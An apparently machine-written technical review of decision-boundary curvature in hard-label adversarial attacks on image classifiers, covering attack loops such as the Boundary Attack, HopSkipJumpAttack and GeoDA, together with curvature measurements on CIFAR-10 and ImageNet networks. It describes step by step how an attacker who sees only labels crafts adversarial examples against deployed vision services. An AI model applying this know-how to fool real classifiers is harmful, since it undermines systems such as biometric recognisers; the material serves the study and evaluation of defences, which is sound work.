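# Decision-boundary geometry and gradient estimation from labels in decision-based adversarial attacks

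## Label queries, decision boundaries and what "flat" means

A decision-based adversarial attack, also called a hard-label attack, looks for a small change to an input, usually an image, that alters the label a classifier gives it. The attacker can learn nothing from the classifier except labels. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and to a person it often looks just like the original. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular label. Attackers try to keep both the number of label queries and the distance between the changed image and the original small. Distance here means Euclidean distance, and one query means sending the classifier one input and getting back its top label.

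Many of these attacks save queries by treating the surface between two labels as flat near the image. The literature uses "flat" in at least three senses, and whether the surface is flat depends on the sense.

### What a label reveals

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys attacks on classifiers whose weights the attacker does not know, and sorts most of them by what the attacker has to work with. In a score-based attack, the classifier returns a number for every class. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network and hopes that inputs that fool it will also fool the original. In a decision-based attack, the classifier returns only a label.

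An attacker who can see scores can change the image slightly, measure how much the correct class's score drops, and so estimate a slope. This doesn't work with labels. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) explain in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that the label is a step function of the input, so small changes leave it the same and numerical derivatives come out as zero. In an untargeted attack, each query yields one bit, right label or wrong label, and deep inside a class's region the attacker already knows the answer. The bit is informative only close to the surface where the label changes, which is why these attacks query there.

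Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the attacker can get the label of any input they send and has one misclassified version of the image, however distorted. The labels don't show how close an input is to changing class, or which class came second. Cloud vision services and biometric recognisers often return only the label, as Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*.

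Label-only attacks are also useful for testing defences, because a defence can make a network look robust by spoiling its gradients. Defensive distillation was the standard example in 2017. This training method saturates the class probabilities at 0 and 1, so the gradient vanishes. It cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the rate returned to almost 100% once attackers used the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed. Brendel and colleagues broke the distilled networks with an attack that used only labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the median squared distance per pixel between original and adversarial images was 0.0042 with distillation and 0.0036 without. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, distillation raised it from 5.6 to 13 millionths. They describe these results as fairly similar, which slightly understates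 the difference on CIFAR-10 (about a factor of 1.5 in unsquared distance, by calculation), but distillation still gave far less protection than the gradient-based attacks had suggested.

In *HopSkipJumpAttack*, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) ran a later label-only attack against several defences, including distillation and adversarial training, and recommended it as an easy first check on any new defence. Finding an adversarial example at distance 0.5 proves that the minimal distance is at most 0.5, but a failed search within some query budget is very weak evidence of robustness.

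### The boundary, its normal and its curvature

A classifier gives input x a score f_i(x) for each class i. Let i be the correct class and j a wrong one. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) define the decision boundary between the two as the set of inputs where F(x) = f_i(x) − f_j(x) equals zero. In an untargeted attack, j is whichever wrong class scores highest, so the overall boundary consists of pieces of these pairwise boundaries and may have creases where two wrong classes tie. The attacker learns only the sign of F(x), not its value.

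Each input is a point in a space of d dimensions, one for each colour channel of each pixel. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 32×32 pixels and three colour channels, d is 3,072. For a 224×224 colour image, the usual size in work on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, d is 150,528. The boundary is a surface of d − 1 dimensions in that space.

At each smooth point of the boundary, the gradient of F is perpendicular to the surface, and scaling it to length one gives the normal, w. The straight line from an image to its nearest boundary point meets the boundary at a right angle, because if it met at a slant, another boundary point nearby would be closer to the image. So an attacker who knew the normal at the nearest point would know the best direction to push the image.

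To say how much the boundary bends at a point, pick a direction tangent to it and slice the surface with the plane that contains this direction and the normal. The slice is a curve, and its curvature is one over the radius of the circle that fits it best there. Different tangent directions give different curvatures. The principal curvatures κ₁, …, κ_{d−1} are the ones obtained by taking the direction of largest curvature, then the largest among directions perpendicular to that one, and so on until the tangent directions run out. Their average is the mean curvature. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) gives the picture to keep in mind: near the point, the boundary is roughly a paraboloid. After a sideways move with components t₁, …, t_{d−1} along the principal directions, the surface has left its tangent plane by about

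½ (κ₁t₁² + κ₂t₂² + … + κ_{d−1}t_{d−1}²).

All of this holds at one boundary point. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) warns that some work, including the paper itself, uses "principal direction" more loosely to mean a direction shared across many images, with its curvature averaged over those images.

The sign of a curvature depends on convention, because swapping the two scores in F flips it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, put the correct class first and count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the image. They add that at the boundary point closest to the image, a positive curvature must have a radius larger than the distance to the image. A boundary that curved more tightly around the image would come closer to it somewhere else. Curvature away from the image has no such limit.

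Cheng and colleagues use a toy classifier on the plane that returns label 1 when the squared length of the input is at least 0.4 and label 0 otherwise. Its boundary is a circle of radius 0.632, with curvature 1/0.632 = 1.58 everywhere. In d dimensions, the same rule gives a sphere, whose principal curvatures are all equal, so their mean describes the surface completely. A saddle, by contrast, rises in one tangent direction and falls in the other, like a mountain pass. If its two curvatures are κ and −κ, their mean is zero however large κ is. Paiton and colleagues found curvatures of both signs, as at a saddle, at every boundary point they measured.

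### The Boundary Attack and the loop that replaced it

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a random walk that makes no explicit use of this geometry. An untargeted attack starts from an image of pure noise that the classifier labels differently from the original. At each step the attacker draws a random displacement, scales it to a small fraction of the current distance to the original, and adjusts it so that the new point is as far from the original as the old one. If the label is still wrong, the attacker moves a little towards the original and queries again. The attacker discards any move that brings back the correct label.

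The attacker sets the step size using the rule of thumb that, near a flat boundary, a small sideways step should keep the wrong label about half the time. The attacker shortens the steps when the share that keep the wrong label falls well below 50%, and lengthens them when it is near 50% or higher.

The walk ended at distances comparable to those of the best gradient-based attacks of its day, but at a price. On ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, it took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, against 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the gradient-based attack of Carlini and Wagner. Chen and colleagues trace part of this waste to the rejected steps. A displacement that restores the correct label is evidence about where the boundary runs, and the random walk makes no use of it. Their own attack does, and two years after the Boundary Attack they capped their experiments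 at 25,000 queries per image. The loop they use, with variations, is the common one for attacks that estimate a normal:

1. Find a wrongly labelled start. For an untargeted attack, blend the image with more and more random noise until the label changes. For a targeted one, take any image of the wanted class.
2. Search for the boundary on the line between the image and the start. Query the midpoint, keep the half whose two ends have different labels, and repeat. At the tolerance that Chen and colleagues set, this takes 18 queries for CIFAR-10 and 26 for a 224×224 image (calculated from their formula).
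3. Estimate the normal. Query many short random displacements, or probes, around the boundary point. Roughly speaking, add up the probes that got a wrong label, subtract those that got the correct one, and call the resulting direction ŵ. Chen and colleagues use 100 probes in the first round and more in later ones.
4. Move along ŵ, deeper into the wrongly labelled region. The first step tried is long, and the attacker halves it until the label at the new point is wrong.
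5. Return to the boundary with another binary search towards the image, and start again from step 3 at what is, with luck, a smaller distance.

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) changes the fourth step by returning to the original image and moving from there along ŵ until the label changes. If the boundary were a plane and ŵ exact, this would reach the nearest boundary point on the first attempt. Of these methods, it relies most on the boundary being flat, so it would suffer most if that assumption were wrong.

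### Searching over directions

A second family of attacks does not use the boundary's normal. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two families. The second goes back to Cheng and colleagues, who define g(v), for a unit vector v, as the smallest distance one must travel from the image along v before the label becomes wrong. The smallest value of g over all directions is the minimal distance r. Although the label changes abruptly, g usually varies continuously with v, so an attacker can minimise it by standard methods that need only function values.

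To find those values with no prior information, Cheng and colleagues query points outwards in small steps until the label changes, then do a binary search inside the last step. They take small steps because a ray may cross the boundary several times, and a binary search started from a distant point can settle on a crossing that isn't the first. *Sign-OPT* (2019) includes the same caveat, that binary search alone is valid only in a small local region. Once g(v) is known, Xu and colleagues use one query to test whether a slightly different direction v′ is better than v. They go the distance g(v) along v′ and query the label there. If the label is wrong, the boundary is no farther away along v′ than along v.

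The shape of g also depends on how flat the boundary is. For a flat boundary at distance r with normal w, g(v) is r divided by the cosine of the angle between v and w. Its only minimum is r, at v = w, and it reaches 2r when the angle is 60 degrees. For an image at the centre of the circle above, g is 0.632 in every direction, so searching over directions cannot reduce it.

### Three claims, and the length they leave out

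"Flat" can mean that the boundary's mean curvature is small. Rahmati and colleagues start from this claim and then replace the boundary with a hyperplane. It can also mean that most principal curvatures are small, which Fawzi and colleagues reported in 2017 for two small CIFAR-10 networks. An attacker who wants to travel along the boundary instead needs the product of curvature and minimal distance to be small in the directions of travel. The convergence theorem in *GeoDA* assumes a condition of this kind, κr < 1, where κ is a worst-case curvature rather than an average.

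A saddle-shaped boundary can have zero mean curvature and still be far from its tangent plane. Suppose the image is at distance r from the centre of a saddle, where the principal curvatures are 0.8/r and −0.8/r. Their mean is zero, but the paraboloid formula puts the surface 0.4r from the tangent plane after a sideways move of length r along either principal direction, above the plane in one and below it in the other. An attacker who uses the plane to approximate the boundary there is off by 40% of the distance they are trying to minimise.

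High dimension makes the gap wider. Suppose that at a CIFAR-10 boundary point one principal curvature is −4/r and the other 3,070 are each 0.0013/r, just enough to cancel it. Now the mean is zero and all but one of the curvatures are tiny, so both of the weaker claims hold. In the one bad direction, a sideways move of only r/2 takes the surface r/2 away from the plane. Exact cancellation isn't even needed. With the other 3,070 curvatures at zero, the mean is still only −0.0013/r, because averaging dilutes the large one. (These figures are calculations from the paraboloid formula, not measurements.)

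The mean curvature still matters for the probes in step 3 of the loop. A random tangent displacement of length ρ has components along all the principal directions, and on average the surface departs from the tangent plane by half the mean curvature times ρ². An attack's moves are not random in this way, though. Fawzi and colleagues found that classifiers are most vulnerable along the few directions in which the boundary curves, and Paiton and colleagues found larger curvatures in subspaces built from adversarial directions than in random ones.

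Curvature has units of one over length, so it can only be called small relative to some length. Rescaling the pixels from the range 0–1 to the range 0–255 divides every curvature by 255 without changing the classifier, but the product of curvature and distance stays the same. The toy circle has a curvature of 1.58 everywhere. For an image 0.1 inside the boundary, the product is 0.16, and after a sideways move of 0.1 the circle is only 0.008 away from its tangent. For an image at the centre, the product is exactly 1, and the tangent line gives the attacker no information about which way to go.

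Whether a boundary counts as flat in an attack depends on two lengths, the probe radius and the distance to the image. Chen and colleagues set the probe radius to the current distance divided by d, so for CIFAR-10 the probes are about 3,000 times shorter than the distance still to be covered. If the boundary's curvature is one over the current distance, the boundary leaves its tangent plane by at most 0.016% of the probe's length across a probe. This is small even compared with the 1.8% or so that a random probe typically extends along the normal. Across a sideways move as long as the current distance, the same bound is 50% of the move's length. The boundary can therefore be treated as flat when estimating the normal, but not when using that estimate to make a move that long.

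Rahmati and colleagues choose the probe size by experiment, so that about half of the probes around a boundary point get the correct label. When the probes were too short, all the labels were wrong because binary search had left the point slightly on the wrong side. When they were too long, all the labels were wrong because the noise ruined the image. An even split is a sensible target, but it doesn't prove that the boundary is flat, because random probes around the centre of a symmetric saddle also split evenly, at any length and for any κ.

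## Measuring boundary curvature with full access to the network

Anyone with the network's weights can calculate the boundary's curvature from derivatives, while an attacker who sees only labels has to guess it. A few groups have done this calculation, mostly for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their results support the view that the boundary near an image is almost flat in most directions, but the evidence that adversarial perturbations tend to point in the few curved directions is less clear.

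### The curvature formula

Let z be a boundary point and let F, as before, be the correct class's score minus the wrong one's. Write ∇F for the gradient of F at z, H for its Hessian (the d × d matrix of second derivatives) and w = ∇F/|∇F| for the unit normal. Now move a short distance t from z along a unit vector v that is tangent to the boundary. This usually leaves the boundary, and a small correction s along w leads back to it. To second order, the two moves change F by s|∇F| + ½t²vᵀHv. On the boundary F stays at zero, so

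s = −½ t² (vᵀHv / |∇F|).

Comparing this with the paraboloid formula gives a curvature along v of vᵀHv/|∇F|, up to a sign. F is positive on the image's side of the boundary, so a positive vᵀHv means the boundary bends away from the image. Paiton and colleagues use the opposite convention, so they put a minus sign in front.

Dividing by |∇F| makes the curvature independent of the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten changes no labels and multiplies both H and ∇F by ten, so the curvature stays the same.

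To get all the principal curvatures together, take the matrix P = I − wwᵀ, which deletes the part of a vector that lies along the normal and leaves tangent vectors alone. The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues, on the tangent space, of

PHP / |∇F|.

This matrix acts on all d dimensions, so it has one more eigenvalue than the boundary has principal curvatures. The extra eigenvalue is always zero, and its eigenvector is w. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole et al., 2016) uses the same formula.

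### Are the earlier formulas wrong?

Paiton and colleagues say that only their own method, which first rewrites the boundary as the graph of a function, gives correct values. They tested this on a surface with known curvature, a spherical level set of the function F(x) = |x|². On a sphere of radius R in n dimensions, all n − 1 principal curvatures equal 1/R. Their method returns 1/R almost to machine precision, and they report average errors as large as 5 for Poole's formula.

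Poole's formula is exact on the sphere, and the error reported for it comes from counting a zero eigenvalue as a principal curvature. On the sphere the gradient has length 2R and the Hessian is 2I, so PHP/|∇F| equals P/R. Its eigenvalues are 1/R, repeated n − 1 times, and one zero that belongs to the normal. Counting that zero as a principal curvature gives an error of 1/R in one value out of n, which averages to 1/(nR). This average is 5 for n = 2 and R = 0.1, and 0.01 for n = 10 and R = 10. It matches the reported error in all nine combinations of n and R that Paiton and colleagues tried.

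They also argue that projecting the Hessian uses the wrong normal for a level set, but the formula they derive in their appendix for tangent vectors is the Hessian divided by |∇F| (with a minus sign), which is Poole's formula again. On CIFAR-10, the extra zero eigenvalue would change the mean curvature by one part in 3,072.

Fawzi and colleagues incorrectly print the projection as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, with the full gradient instead of the unit normal. Paiton and colleagues found the same expression in a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, one of Fawzi's co-authors. This matrix is a projection only if the gradient has length one. On the sphere, it still gives 1/R in every tangent direction, but along the normal it gives (1 − 4R²)²/R instead of zero, for an average error of |16R³ − 8R|/n.

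The published test doesn't show that error either. For n = 2 and R = 1, the printed formula should be off by 4, but Paiton and colleagues report 24. Their nine figures instead fit |16nR³ − 8R|, assuming they cut off digits rather than rounding. You get this expression if you subtract the single number |∇F|² from every entry of the identity matrix, which is an easy mistake to make in code by taking an inner product instead of an outer one. So the test probably overstates the printed formula's error.

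If Fawzi's code shared the misprint, the faulty matrix would still leave tangent vectors unchanged. By Cauchy's interlacing theorem, one true curvature would then lie between each pair of consecutive computed eigenvalues. A plot of 3,072 values, nearly all close to zero, would therefore look much the same with or without the error. The error matters more for the eigenvectors, because one of the leading "curved directions" could really be the normal.

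A 2018 formula in the same comparison omits the division by |∇F|. Its values depend on how steeply the scores change and don't have units of one over length, so they can't be compared with the minimal distance.

### Boundaries made of flat pieces

The formula is not useful for most image classifiers if applied literally. Their hidden units are usually rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that as long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network reduces to one linear map, Γx + β. The score difference is then also linear, so H is zero and the boundary is a piece of a hyperplane, with zero curvature. Where a unit switches, Γ changes and the boundary bends abruptly, so its curvature is undefined there.

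One remedy is to calculate the gradient at two points a distance h apart and divide the change by h. This finite difference approximates Hv without second derivatives, and it averages the bends between the two points. The result depends on h. For example, a regular polygon with 100 sides drawn around a circle of radius 1 has sides about 0.063 long, and its direction turns by 0.063 radians at each corner. A step of 0.01 usually gives a curvature of zero and, about one time in six, a curvature of 6.3. A step of 0.5 crosses about eight corners and gives roughly 1, the curvature of the circle. Neither step gives a wrong answer, but only the larger one is useful for planning a move of length 0.5.

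In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr note that the curvature of a ReLU network's boundary is, strictly speaking, zero or undefined, and that the finite differences they and Fawzi's group used in effect measure the curvature of a smooth approximation of the boundary. Neither group reports how its values change with the step size h.

For their curvature measurements, Paiton and colleagues instead removed the bends by training networks with exponential linear units, whose slope changes continuously. They call these units twice differentiable, although the second derivative jumps at zero; a continuous slope is enough to remove the bends. The swap had little effect on accuracy, but their measurements describe smooth variants of the networks that attackers usually face.

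### Few curved directions, shared between images

In 2017 Fawzi and colleagues measured the boundary curvature of two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, LeNet and Network-in-Network (NiN). For each of 1,000 validation images, they found the closest boundary point they could and calculated all the principal curvatures there. In both networks, the large majority of the curvatures, averaged over the images, were close to zero. The rest were clearly positive or negative, with a bias toward negative values.

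The average curvature near natural images is negative in the paper's text, but positive in the accompanying table for 97% of the images on LeNet and 94% on NiN. The most likely explanation is that the order of the two scores changed between the two places. For a boundary that bends away from the image, the formula gives positive values when the correct class comes first and negative values when it comes second, as it does in the paper's detection algorithm. If so, the text and table agree that the boundary mostly bends away from natural images. Paiton and colleagues found the same tendency in normally trained networks.

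Part of this bias may come from measuring at the boundary point closest to the image. Only curvature towards the image is limited there, which cuts off one tail of the distribution.

Fawzi and colleagues next tested whether the boundary curves along the same directions near different images. They collected the most curved directions at boundary points near 100 training images and extracted the directions these points had in common. They then compared the curvature along these shared directions with the curvature along random ones at 1,000 boundary points near images they had not used. On LeNet, the boundary was far more curved along the leading shared directions. Displayed as images, these directions look like small patches of stripes.

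Noise inside a subspace of 200 such directions changed many more labels than equally strong noise outside it. DeepFool is an attack that uses gradients to find a nearby boundary point. Its perturbations had 0.64 of their length in this subspace on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN, compared with 0.25 for random vectors, which is close to the expected √(200/3072) ≈ 0.255.

The curved subspace has 6.5% of the dimensions but holds 41% of the perturbation's squared length (which adds up across perpendicular directions) on LeNet and 36% on NiN. By calculation, the average dimension inside the subspace holds ten times as much as the average dimension outside it on LeNet, and eight times as much on NiN. Adversarial perturbations therefore lie disproportionately in the curved subspace, though more than half of their squared length is outside it.

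This is possible because the 200 directions come from other images. The perturbation to an image's nearest boundary point runs along the normal there, so it is perpendicular to every principal direction at that point. But a direction in which the boundary curves near one image is part of the normal near another.

Jetley and colleagues offer an explanation for this. They followed class scores along the curved directions and found curves of nearly the same shape for almost every image, shifted up or down. Many were roughly symmetrical, like a valley. The second derivative of such a curve is similar wherever an image sits on it, but the slope is zero at the bottom and steep on the sides. Images at the bottom and on the sides therefore all have curvature in that direction, but those on the sides also have a slope, which tilts the normal towards that direction.

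An attack that uses labels starts at a boundary point well away from the nearest one and has to turn towards the nearest one. If the turn resembles the perturbations that DeepFool found, much of it takes place in directions where a plane fits the boundary badly. But the attack's random probes have about 93% of their squared length outside the curved subspace, so they mostly sample the flat part of the boundary, and the attacker could easily conclude that all of it is flat.

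The 0.64 may be unreliable. If Fawzi's code used the projection as printed, the set of curved directions may include normals, and its overlap with adversarial perturbations would then be partly an artifact of the method. The later measurements by Paiton and colleagues don't have this weakness.

### The same directions carry the classification

In 2018, Jetley and colleagues tested whether the curved directions are defects that a defender could filter out. For each class, they used DeepFool to push images of other classes to that class's boundary, averaged the Hessians of the score difference over the images, and took the eigenvectors of the average. They skipped the tangent projection and the division by |∇F|, so the eigenvalues rank directions by how strongly the score bends but aren't curvatures in the strict sense.

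Then they kept only the part of each image that lay in a chosen subspace. With a modest number of the directions per class in which the boundary curved most, the networks in many cases still classified both training and test images about as well as they did whole images. The same number of the flattest directions was nearly useless for classification. Perturbations from three different attacks were concentrated in the same subspaces that the networks used for classification. When they restricted DeepFool to a subspace that the network hardly used, the attack needed much larger perturbations.

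In one example from NiN, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer makes the network label it a frog, and subtracting them has a similar effect. Moving the image along the flattest directions barely changes the scores over a wide range of step sizes.

So a network that was flat in every direction, in the sense of these experiments, would barely be able to classify images. An attacker also gains little by staying in the flat directions, where the linear approximation is good but moving an image has almost no effect. Other work uses shared curved directions to explain universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on most images, and supports the explanation with testable theorems.

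A decision boundary can be curved even in an untrained network. Poole and colleagues studied networks with random weights and about 1,000 smooth units per layer. If the weights are large enough, two similar inputs drift apart from layer to layer, a regime they call chaotic. They put a flat boundary at the output and traced it back to the input. Its four most positive and four most negative principal curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers in between.

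This doesn't contradict the measurements on trained networks, since eight extreme values out of a thousand are weak evidence about the typical one. But it does show that a deep architecture doesn't guarantee a flat boundary. If trained networks behaved the same way, curvature should depend strongly on depth, but the limited evidence suggests it doesn't. Paiton and colleagues found similar curvatures in a 50-layer and a 70-layer network. That comparison covered only ten images, and both are residual networks, which have shortcut connections that Poole's random networks lack.

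### Fifty perpendicular directions

The most thorough measurements are by Paiton and colleagues (2026). They used two architectures for CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16, each in a normally trained version and a version adversarially trained with perturbations of size 0.5.

For each of 100 test images, ten per class, they first used an optimiser with access to the gradients to search for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. They then searched for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on up to 50. Because the search may miss the true minimum, the lengths are upper bounds on it. The table gives the accuracy under perturbations of up to the stated length in the first or the tenth direction. The unperturbed accuracies are 95.3% and 90.8%.

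| Length | Normal training, 1st direction | Normal training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

On the normally trained network, a perturbation of length 0.5 was enough to reach the decision boundary in each of ten perpendicular directions for every image. The distance to the boundary grew slowly after the first few directions. Along random combinations of these directions, the boundary was usually not much farther away, though it bulged outwards for some images. These random samples leave out boundary points that would need impossible pixel values, so they cover as few as 40% of the random directions on the normally trained network and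 60% on the adversarially trained one.

The distances provide a check on the flat model that doesn't involve curvature. If a hyperplane is at distance r, the distance to it along a direction at angle θ to the normal is r/cos θ. The squared cosines of the angles between the normal and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. So if ten mutually perpendicular directions all reach the plane within 0.25, the nearest point on the plane is at most 0.25/√10, or about 0.079, away.

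The table contradicts this for a large share of the images. After allowing for the unperturbed accuracy, 89 of the 100 images on the normally trained network have a tenth perturbation no longer than 0.25, and 54 have a first perturbation longer than 0.1, so at least 43 must belong to both groups. If the first nine perturbations are no longer than the tenth, a single plane would have put a boundary point within 0.079 of each of those images, but an optimiser designed to find the nearest boundary point found none within 0.1.

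The boundary around these images is therefore not a single plane, but it could still consist of several, because a ten-class problem has nine wrong classes, each with its own surface. Paiton and colleagues found different wrong labels around the same images, and adversarial training made these labels more varied for eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50. An attack that fits one plane at a time can still work on a boundary made of several planes if it stays near one of them.

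### Curvature in adversarial and random subspaces

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature on ResNet-50 at adversarial boundary points for 50 of the images, in ten of the perpendicular directions for each. They also measured it at boundary points between pairs of ordinary test images. Mean curvature was larger in magnitude at the adversarial points. A targeted attack normally starts on the line between two images and is supposed to end near an adversarial point, so it should move from a flatter part of the boundary to a more curved one.

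They then restricted the curvature calculation to subspaces. If the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace and S is the matrix of curvatures, the restricted matrix is QSQᵀ. Its eigenvalues measure how much the boundary bends within the subspace. These eigenvalues were notably larger in subspaces built from adversarial directions than in random ones.

Low curvature in random subspaces is weak evidence that the boundary is flat, because the curvature along a random direction averages over all the principal curvatures, and a few large ones barely affect it. Suppose that 25 of the 3,071 principal curvatures are +1, another 25 are −1 and the rest are zero. The curvature along a random direction then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.003 (by calculation). The strong curvature in adversarial subspaces is more informative. It supports Fawzi's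 finding with a calculation that treats the tangent space properly, and on much larger networks.

Results on MNIST were similar, but the boundary was farther away. Moving a distance of 2 in the first direction was enough to fool the normally trained network on nearly every image, compared with 0.25 on CIFAR-10. Curvatures were lower overall on MNIST, but after adversarial training the boundary curved more within adversarial subspaces than it did on CIFAR-10.

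Most pixels in MNIST digits are pure black or pure white, so they can change in only one direction. The optimiser found fewer than 30 perpendicular directions for over 95% of the 500 test images. In six-dimensional adversarial subspaces of the normally trained network, the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range in 90% of sampled directions. For attacks on such images, pixel limits can be a greater obstacle than curvature. The distances varied less across five random starts for training the MNIST networks than across images.

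Paiton and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues both plot their curvatures instead of tabulating them. Neither group reports curvature multiplied by distance for individual images, so a curvature that looks negligible on the plot could still affect an attack that has to cover a long distance.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in these experiments, both near adversarial points and between ordinary images. The effect was stronger close to the images and much weaker in random subspaces, as one would expect if those subspaces mainly show an average. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy does.

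Flatter boundaries in adversarially trained networks do not necessarily make attacks that rely on flatness work better, because the distances are also larger. In the table, the median length of the first perturbation is between 0.1 and 0.25 for the normally trained network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one, an increase by a factor of between 2 and 10. The product of curvature and distance falls only if curvature falls by more than that factor, and the published plots don't include the figures needed to check whether it does.

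Adversarial training also doesn't show that flatness makes a network robust, because it changes many things at once. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) intervened more directly in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, penalising curvature during training to make networks more robust. According to Paiton and colleagues' comparison, however, this curvature comes from the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss that training minimises, which is different from the curvature of the boundary.

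A case with two classes shows how the two are related. The cross-entropy loss for the correct class is log(1 + e^(−F)). At a boundary point, where F = 0, its Hessian is

¼ ∇F∇Fᵀ − ½ H.

Along a tangent direction, the first term vanishes and the second has size ½|κ||∇F|, where κ is the boundary's curvature in that direction. Along the normal, the first term equals ¼|∇F|² even if the boundary is flat. Halving all the scores leaves the labels, the boundary and its curvature unchanged, but reduces the first term to a quarter of its size and the second to half.

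A penalty on loss curvature can therefore push a network to flatten its boundary, make its scores less steep, or both. If the network becomes more robust, this is some evidence that curvature and vulnerability are correlated, as Paiton and colleagues also found when they compared training methods, but it can't show that boundary curvature is the cause. A cleaner experiment would hold the size of the gradient fixed and penalise only PHP/|∇F|.

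### Larger networks

Attack papers usually report results on ImageNet as well, but there is little direct evidence of boundary curvature there. Fawzi and colleagues considered calculating all the principal curvatures intractable for large problems. For three ImageNet networks of the time (GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-19), they estimated only the average curvature, by evaluating the formula along random directions. They did this at the image itself, assuming the boundary was close enough for the result to apply there.

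The sign of this estimate detected DeepFool's adversarial examples with over 95% accuracy on GoogLeNet. It also recovered the original label of perturbed images in 92% of cases on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. This works because DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so the original and perturbed images have almost the same nearest boundary point but lie on opposite sides of the boundary, which therefore bends towards one and away from the other. Detection got worse when the perturbations were two or five times longer.

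The experiment suggests that boundaries of large networks bend away from natural images on average, which leaves the individual curvatures open.

The same paper also shows that ImageNet boundaries aren't flat over long distances. If every boundary between two classes were a hyperplane, each class's region would be convex, and a blend of any number of images with the same label would keep that label. Blends of two images kept it about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually didn't. Photographs are much farther from each other than from the boundary, so this result isn't evidence about the last steps of an attack, but it is relevant to the start of a targeted attack, which begins at that range.

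Jetley and colleagues also ran experiments on ImageNet, but did not measure curvature there. They showed that, to classify these images too, networks rely on the directions that DeepFool perturbations have in common. Because of memory limits, they shrank the perturbations to 100×100 or 120×120 pixels.

For vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, the closest work is *Curved Representation Space of Vision Transformers* (2022). It moves the 50,000 ImageNet validation images along straight lines in input space and measures how much their paths curve inside the network. It also measures how far an image can move before the label changes, for a small transformer, DeiT-Ti, and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. Neither measurement gives the boundary's curvature. For example, if a network bent the path only in coordinates that its last layer ignores,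 the boundary would remain flat.

None of these works includes principal curvatures at boundary points of an ImageNet-scale network or a vision transformer. Such measurements may exist elsewhere, but they don't seem to be common. The size of the Hessian only partly justifies this gap. For a 224×224 colour image, the Hessian has about 23 billion entries, or 91 gigabytes at four bytes each, compared with 38 megabytes for CIFAR-10 (by calculation). But Jetley and colleagues never stored a Hessian, even for small images. Their eigenvalue routine needed only Hessian-vector products (Hv), each of which requires a couple of gradient evaluations, and such a routine can find the few largest curvatures without calculating the rest.

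## Testing the flat model by its predictions

Researchers can test how flat a boundary is without calculating its curvature. If the boundary near an image is a hyperplane at distance r, then r determines how far away the boundary is in other directions and how often random noise changes the label. Both are easy to measure, even on large ImageNet networks.

### The nearest boundary point in a random subspace

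Suppose the boundary is a hyperplane with unit normal w, and an attacker may change the image only within a subspace of m dimensions. Let Pw be the part of w that lies in the subspace. The best direction available is along Pw. The cosine of its angle to w is |Pw|, so the plane is r/|Pw| away in that direction. For a random subspace, |Pw|² averages m/d, because the d squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages 1/d. The nearest boundary point in the subspace is therefore at a distance of about

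r √(d/m).

If the boundary is flat, a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions should meet it at about ten times the minimal distance r. If the image were instead at the centre of a spherical region, the distance would be r in every subspace, so measuring it can show that the flat model is wrong. For a single random direction (m = 1), the formula gives only the order of magnitude. For CIFAR-10 it gives 55r, but the calculated median distance is 82r, and the mean is infinite because some directions are almost parallel to the plane.

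A curved boundary can obey the same law if it is flat enough. A perturbation of length r√(d/m) moves the input about that far parallel to the tangent plane, and over that distance a boundary with curvature κ deviates from the plane by about ½κr²d/m. This deviation is small compared with r only if κr is small compared with m/d.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, turn this into a theorem. Their κ is a worst case over the whole boundary between two classes. At each boundary point, they fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it, and κ is one over the radius of the smallest such ball. The theorem requires

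κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂)(m/d)

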